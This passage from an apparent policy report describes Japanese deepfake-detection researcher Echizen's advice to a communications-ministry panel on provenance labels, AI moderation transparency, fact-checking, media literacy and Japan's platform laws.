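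Much of the recent effort has gone into labeling genuine material instead. C2PA, an open standard whose backers include Adobe, Google, Sony and the BBC, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file that can show who took a picture, when, and how it was edited. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports on an October 2026 meeting in Tokyo about such labels. Kodera writes that the task now is to sign real pictures, because AI ones look so convincing, whereas people once expected the labels to help expose fakes.

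The labels are not yet routine in television. In 2025 Sony released the first camcorder that can sign its footage, and news organisations still receive plenty of material from other cameras. Adobe's Premiere editing software supports the standard, but specialised news-editing tools do not, so a label can be lost before the footage reaches viewers. Labelling is further along for still photographs, and broadcasters already receive a growing number with labels.

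Kodera's account supports Echizen's view that detection needs to be supplemented by information attached at the source, though Kodera says little about watermarks. Fake pictures can lack watermarks and real ones can lack C2PA labels, so for now anyone who receives an unmarked video from a stranger has to rely on a detector or find the original.

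## What Echizen told the government about platforms, fact-checking and public education

Detection software can estimate whether a video is fake, but someone has to decide what to do with the result. Echizen discussed that decision with lawyers, psychologists and journalism specialists in the communications ministry's study group on information in digital space, which first met on 7 November 2023.

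The ministry asked the panel to examine how generative AI and virtual worlds were changing the flow of information, and to recommend specific measures by around summer 2024. An earlier ministry group had favoured voluntary action by platforms against false information. At the first meeting, ministry officials reported that a 2023 review had found only limited progress in the platforms' actions and in their openness about them.

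Every member then answered the same questions about current problems, the meaning of a healthy flow of information, and the duties of everyone involved. Echizen answered as an engineer, mainly interested in technical ways to stop AI-made falsehoods from spreading. The policy advice that followed was brief and appears mostly on the last two slides of the talk on 27 November. Echizen explained some of the reasoning in answers to other members.

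### How open AI moderation should be

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. Echizen wrote on the slide that AI could become an essential technology for this because it is effective and efficient, but when speaking called it essential. The stronger claim is easy to defend for large platforms. Mizutani, a specialist in media law, told the panel in December that AI already did about 90 per cent of the flagging for some kinds of content, because people could not keep up with the daily volume. That figure shows how much platforms depend on AI but doesn't measure the AI's accuracy.

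Echizen agreed that platforms must be open about such systems and accountable for them, but doubted that publishing the software would achieve this. An AI's reasoning is generally a black box, so reading the source code wouldn't show why the system had flagged a particular video. Publishing the training data, or the benchmarks researchers use to score detectors, could also help forgers evade detection. Echizen did not explain how, but a forger could, for example, train a similar detector on the published data and adjust a fake until that detector accepts it, in the hope that the original will too.

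On 15 December Echizen asked Mizutani how much platforms should disclose. Mizutani suggested that they publish how far they rely on AI for each kind of content, how often it wrongly flags posts, and how often it misses posts it should flag. Platforms could share more sensitive information only with qualified researchers, as a bill in the US Congress proposed. Echizen welcomed the answer, repeated that full disclosure would help attackers, and said that balancing transparency against this risk was an important problem.

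The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of this. Ikegai, who studies European digital law, explained that platforms must report indicators of the error rate of their automated moderation and the number of moderators working in each language. X, for example, listed one moderator for Dutch and two for Italian. Dutch users can learn a good deal from such figures, which are of little use to forgers.

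Error rates are a harder case. They vary so much between generators that a breakdown by generator would be far more informative than a single average, but forgers could also use it to choose a generator. Mizutani's restricted access seems best for the breakdown, with the averages open to everyone.

Ema, an AI governance specialist who spoke just before Echizen in November, said outside audits are difficult because developers keep changing AI systems after release. A system's accuracy in use may therefore differ from what the auditor measured. An audit of SYNTHETIQ VISION, which Echizen's group regularly retrains, would need repeating after each major update.

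### Who answers for a mistake

Echizen also asked Mizutani who would be responsible if a platform wrongly told users that information was false, for instance during an election. Mizutani replied that it was very hard to assign blame for individual errors, because moderation is a large system, platforms outsource much of the work, and they do not separate moderation from management as news organisations separate editing from business. He wanted platforms to publish yearly plans showing who makes the rules and how. Such plans would help an investigator trace a bad decision, but would do little for a candidate whose genuine video was labelled "fake" until polling day.

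On 27 November, Ishii, who specialises in privacy law, asked whether society needed to agree on rules for moderation. Echizen answered that engineers could not resolve the consequences of a detector's errors by technical means and would have to work with lawyers and platforms. His answer left open whether the maker of a detector should share liability with the platform that uses it, which matters to NII because it licenses a detector.

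### What Echizen wanted from companies

Echizen asked platforms and AI companies to give researchers data. When Ikegai asked which data, Echizen said researchers needed raw data from real services because their own datasets were too tidy. He said this data would certainly improve accuracy and let researchers design detectors for real conditions from the start. He also wanted companies and universities to develop and test the technology together, with the state taking the lead if possible.

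Echizen made this as a request, saying only that researchers would be very grateful for the data. They did not discuss whether the people in the videos would have to consent. Ishii had raised a related problem at the first meeting, citing an international statement in which privacy regulators called for a privacy assessment before anyone trains a generative AI on personal information. A collection of faces for training a detector carries similar risks, because anyone who stole it could use the faces to make deepfakes.

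The European law would only partly meet the request. It gives approved researchers access to platform data chiefly to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. A researcher might learn how a false video spread but still not get thousands of ordinary phone videos to train on.

At the first meeting, Echizen had also proposed that AI companies, platforms, telecoms firms and broadcasters share information about incidents and risks. AI-made falsehoods tend to move between services, so each company sees only part of the problem, and nobody had yet established a way to assess the risk. The proposal is sensible, but it could go wrong. In a talk in December, Mizutani described American worries about "content cartels", in which platforms, sometimes with governments, privately agree on what to exclude. Sharing a technical description of a known fake would be fairly safe, but a shared list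 of people to ban would need much closer public scrutiny.

### Who chooses the trusted sources

Automated fact-checking compares a statement with information the software treats as reliable. Echizen expected it to complement deepfake detection. The two catch different things, since a genuine recording of someone telling a lie should pass a detector and an AI-made picture may illustrate a true statement.

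The method needs a trusted source to compare against. In November 2023, Echizen explained, researchers were mostly using collections of abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers. If a post claims that a vitamin prevents an infection, the software can search the abstracts for studies of that vitamin and check whether they support the claim. Abstracts can't help with a claim that a bridge collapsed this morning, which has to be compared with a current source that somebody has already checked.

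Echizen therefore asked who would collect reliable information on a large scale, how they would do it, and how they would keep it up to date, but did not name anyone. Echizen predicted that researchers would move into the field quickly once someone solved this problem, which suggests that Echizen considered the comparison software the easier part.

The choice of sources is also political. A government that maintained the collection could define its own statements as true, and a platform could favour its business partners. Okumura, the panel's journalism specialist, spoke straight after Echizen and described how fact-checkers deal with questions of trust. The International Fact-Checking Network accredits organisations that avoid taking sides, disclose their sources and funding, explain their methods and correct their mistakes. Outside assessors read each organisation's articles to check compliance,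 which is slow work that software does not make unnecessary. According to Okumura, an assessor earns about 40,000 yen for work that can last several months, and the network is chronically short of staff and money.

Okumura also described a service used during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Users sent questions to a chatbot, which searched for an answer in fact-check articles by journalists at five news organisations. If it found none, it passed the question to the organisations and later sent the user any answer they produced. The service handled more than 330,000 questions.

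Japan would have had much less material for such a service, so a Japanese chatbot would probably often have found no answer. At the first meeting Tanaka, a cognitive scientist, cited a count of five active fact-checking sites in Japan, against more than 30 in India and more than 70 in the United States. Tanaka warned that these numbers are not proof that Japanese people check facts less.

### Public education and help with decisions

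Echizen's clearest statement on media literacy was one sentence on 7 November 2023. After asking companies to cooperate, Echizen said it was also very important to improve the ICT literacy of platform users and media audiences. ICT literacy is the ministry's term for the skills people need to use digital services well, including judging information. Echizen did not say what to teach or whom to teach.

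Yamaguchi, another member and an economist who surveys the spread of false information, reported that 77.5 per cent of people who had come across a false item had not realised it was false. People with low literacy were more likely to pass false items on, most often in conversation. These findings support Echizen's view that education matters, though they don't show that lessons would change anyone's behaviour. Yamaguchi, who had helped the ministry make teaching materials, said that materials alone were far from enough, and that a campaign with YouTube creators had worked very well.

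Goto, a cybersecurity specialist, passed on a suggestion that young people should make fake images themselves to learn how easy it is. That fits Echizen's opinion that ordinary viewers can hardly recognise a good fake by eye. The three fake portraits were meant to illustrate this. If he is right, there is little point in teaching people to look for odd hair or teeth, and it would be more useful to teach them to ask where a video came from and who else has confirmed it.

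Even good information may not reach the people who need it. On 15 December Tanaka presented an experiment in which participants saw false statements labelled as false and could click to read a correction. Some participants opened at least 40 per cent of the corrections to statements they believed. Others opened only 7 per cent of them, although they were willing to read corrections of claims they already doubted.

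Echizen asked Tanaka about a different design, showing the correction next to the false post, as X does with notes written by users. Since nobody has to click, this could get around the avoidance that Tanaka had found. Tanaka believed that studies existed but could not give exact results on the spot. Some had feared that people who first meet a false claim in its correction would end up believing the claim, but research had not supported this so far.

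But in other experiments that Tanaka described, people who had read and remembered a correction were still influenced by the original falsehood. When people had seen a false claim once, three corrections worked no better than one. These results strengthen the case for preparing people before they encounter misinformation. Tanaka described games and short videos that teach its common tricks, but their effect fades with time, and researchers had tested them mainly in Europe and North America.

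In the 2023 slides, Echizen describes the goal of CREST FakeMedia's decision-support work as a social system that makes information more reliable, which goes beyond filtering what people see. In a table of possible customers, an entertainment company would use the detector to get fakes removed, while a social media platform would show users the detector's confidence score to discourage them from spreading a fake.

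Showing users the detector's score leaves the decision to them and does less damage than deleting the video when the detector is wrong. But users may think a score of 90 per cent means a 90 per cent chance that the video is fake, which may not be true when fakes are rare. A short explanation of what the software found, with a link to the original footage, would probably help more people than a score.

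### Law or voluntary measures

Echizen has endorsed institutional rules as a fallback where technology falls short, without naming a law. At the panel's meeting on 15 April 2024, another member, Kurosaka, presented Originator Profile, a technology that attaches a verifiable identity to an online article so that readers can check who published it. Kurosaka wanted to solve technical problems with technology as far as possible and turn to rules where that failed. Speaking as an engineer, Echizen fully agreed.

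The Japanese word in the minutes, 制度, can mean a law, an official scheme or a formal arrangement run by an industry. Kurosaka had just told Ishii that Originator Profile might suit "co-regulation", in which a law sets the framework and an industry body runs the details. Kurosaka also said that the companies developing it did not necessarily want to tie it to strong regulation. Echizen's agreement is therefore compatible with binding law but is not a call for it. Echizen also did not argue that voluntary measures would be enough.

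Echizen next asked about patents. Companies often put the patents behind a technical standard into a shared pool so that users can license them together. Echizen warned that hundreds or even thousands of patents might be relevant to Originator Profile, and that a company outside the pool could still make a claim. A patent dispute could stop publishers from adopting the standard.

Other members took much clearer positions on regulation at the same meeting. Mori wanted rules on platform transparency and said the government should be prepared to intervene by law if necessary. Okumura feared that rules for platforms would also affect news organisations, and urged the journalists listening to speak up. Echizen's remark does not show agreement with either of them.

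### The final report and the rules since

The panel's final report, published in September 2024, recommended public education, wider fact-checking, research and development, international cooperation, and new rules for platforms. Echizen had spoken in favour of education, fact-checking and research, but several colleagues had too, so the overlap is poor evidence that he personally influenced the report.

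The report also went well beyond Echizen's advice, especially on online advertising, which his two policy slides do not mention. Advertising pays for much false content, and fraudsters also buy advertisements. Ministry officials had already given advertising platforms separate duties in the draft framework of April 2024, and they credited the change to another member, Ochiai.

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association that attended the panel as an observer, objected that the draft report was too broad and poorly defined. Panel members had raised similar concerns. Mizutani said in December 2023 that the panel needed to make clear what "healthy" information meant, and four months later Okumura complained that its meaning was still vague. False information is not illegal in itself, as Mori pointed out, so a duty to deal with it requires a careful definition. Echizen's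 term "fake media" would not have provided one, because whether something counts as fake media can depend on the photographer's intent, which a platform can rarely know.

The objection is weaker against the parts of the report that don't restrict anyone. A school can teach pupils to check sources without a legal definition of healthy information, but a platform ordered to remove a post needs to know exactly what the order covers.

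Japan's main platform law, the Information Distribution Platform Act, took effect in April 2025. Large platforms must provide a way to request the removal of posts that violate someone's rights, normally answer within a week, publish their removal standards and report each year on how they apply them. Someone defamed by a deepfake can file a removal request. The law does not require platforms to remove a post merely because it is false, so a false post about a flood would usually fall outside it if it harmed nobody's reputation. Parliament passed the law in May 2024, four months before the panel reported, so the law cannot have been based on the panel's report.

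The law's publication duties resemble the openness Echizen and Mizutani discussed, but they do not specify how much a platform should reveal about its detection software. Japan also passed a general AI law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government under this law, but it sets no fines for those that don't.

A justice ministry panel has drafted guidelines on voices. Guidelines can explain how existing law applies to an imitation, which would be useful because the Tokyo court dismissed Kenjiro Tsuda's request without deciding that question. Unlike a statute, they do not bind a court. Echizen proposed neither the platform law nor guidelines on voices in his November 2023 talk.
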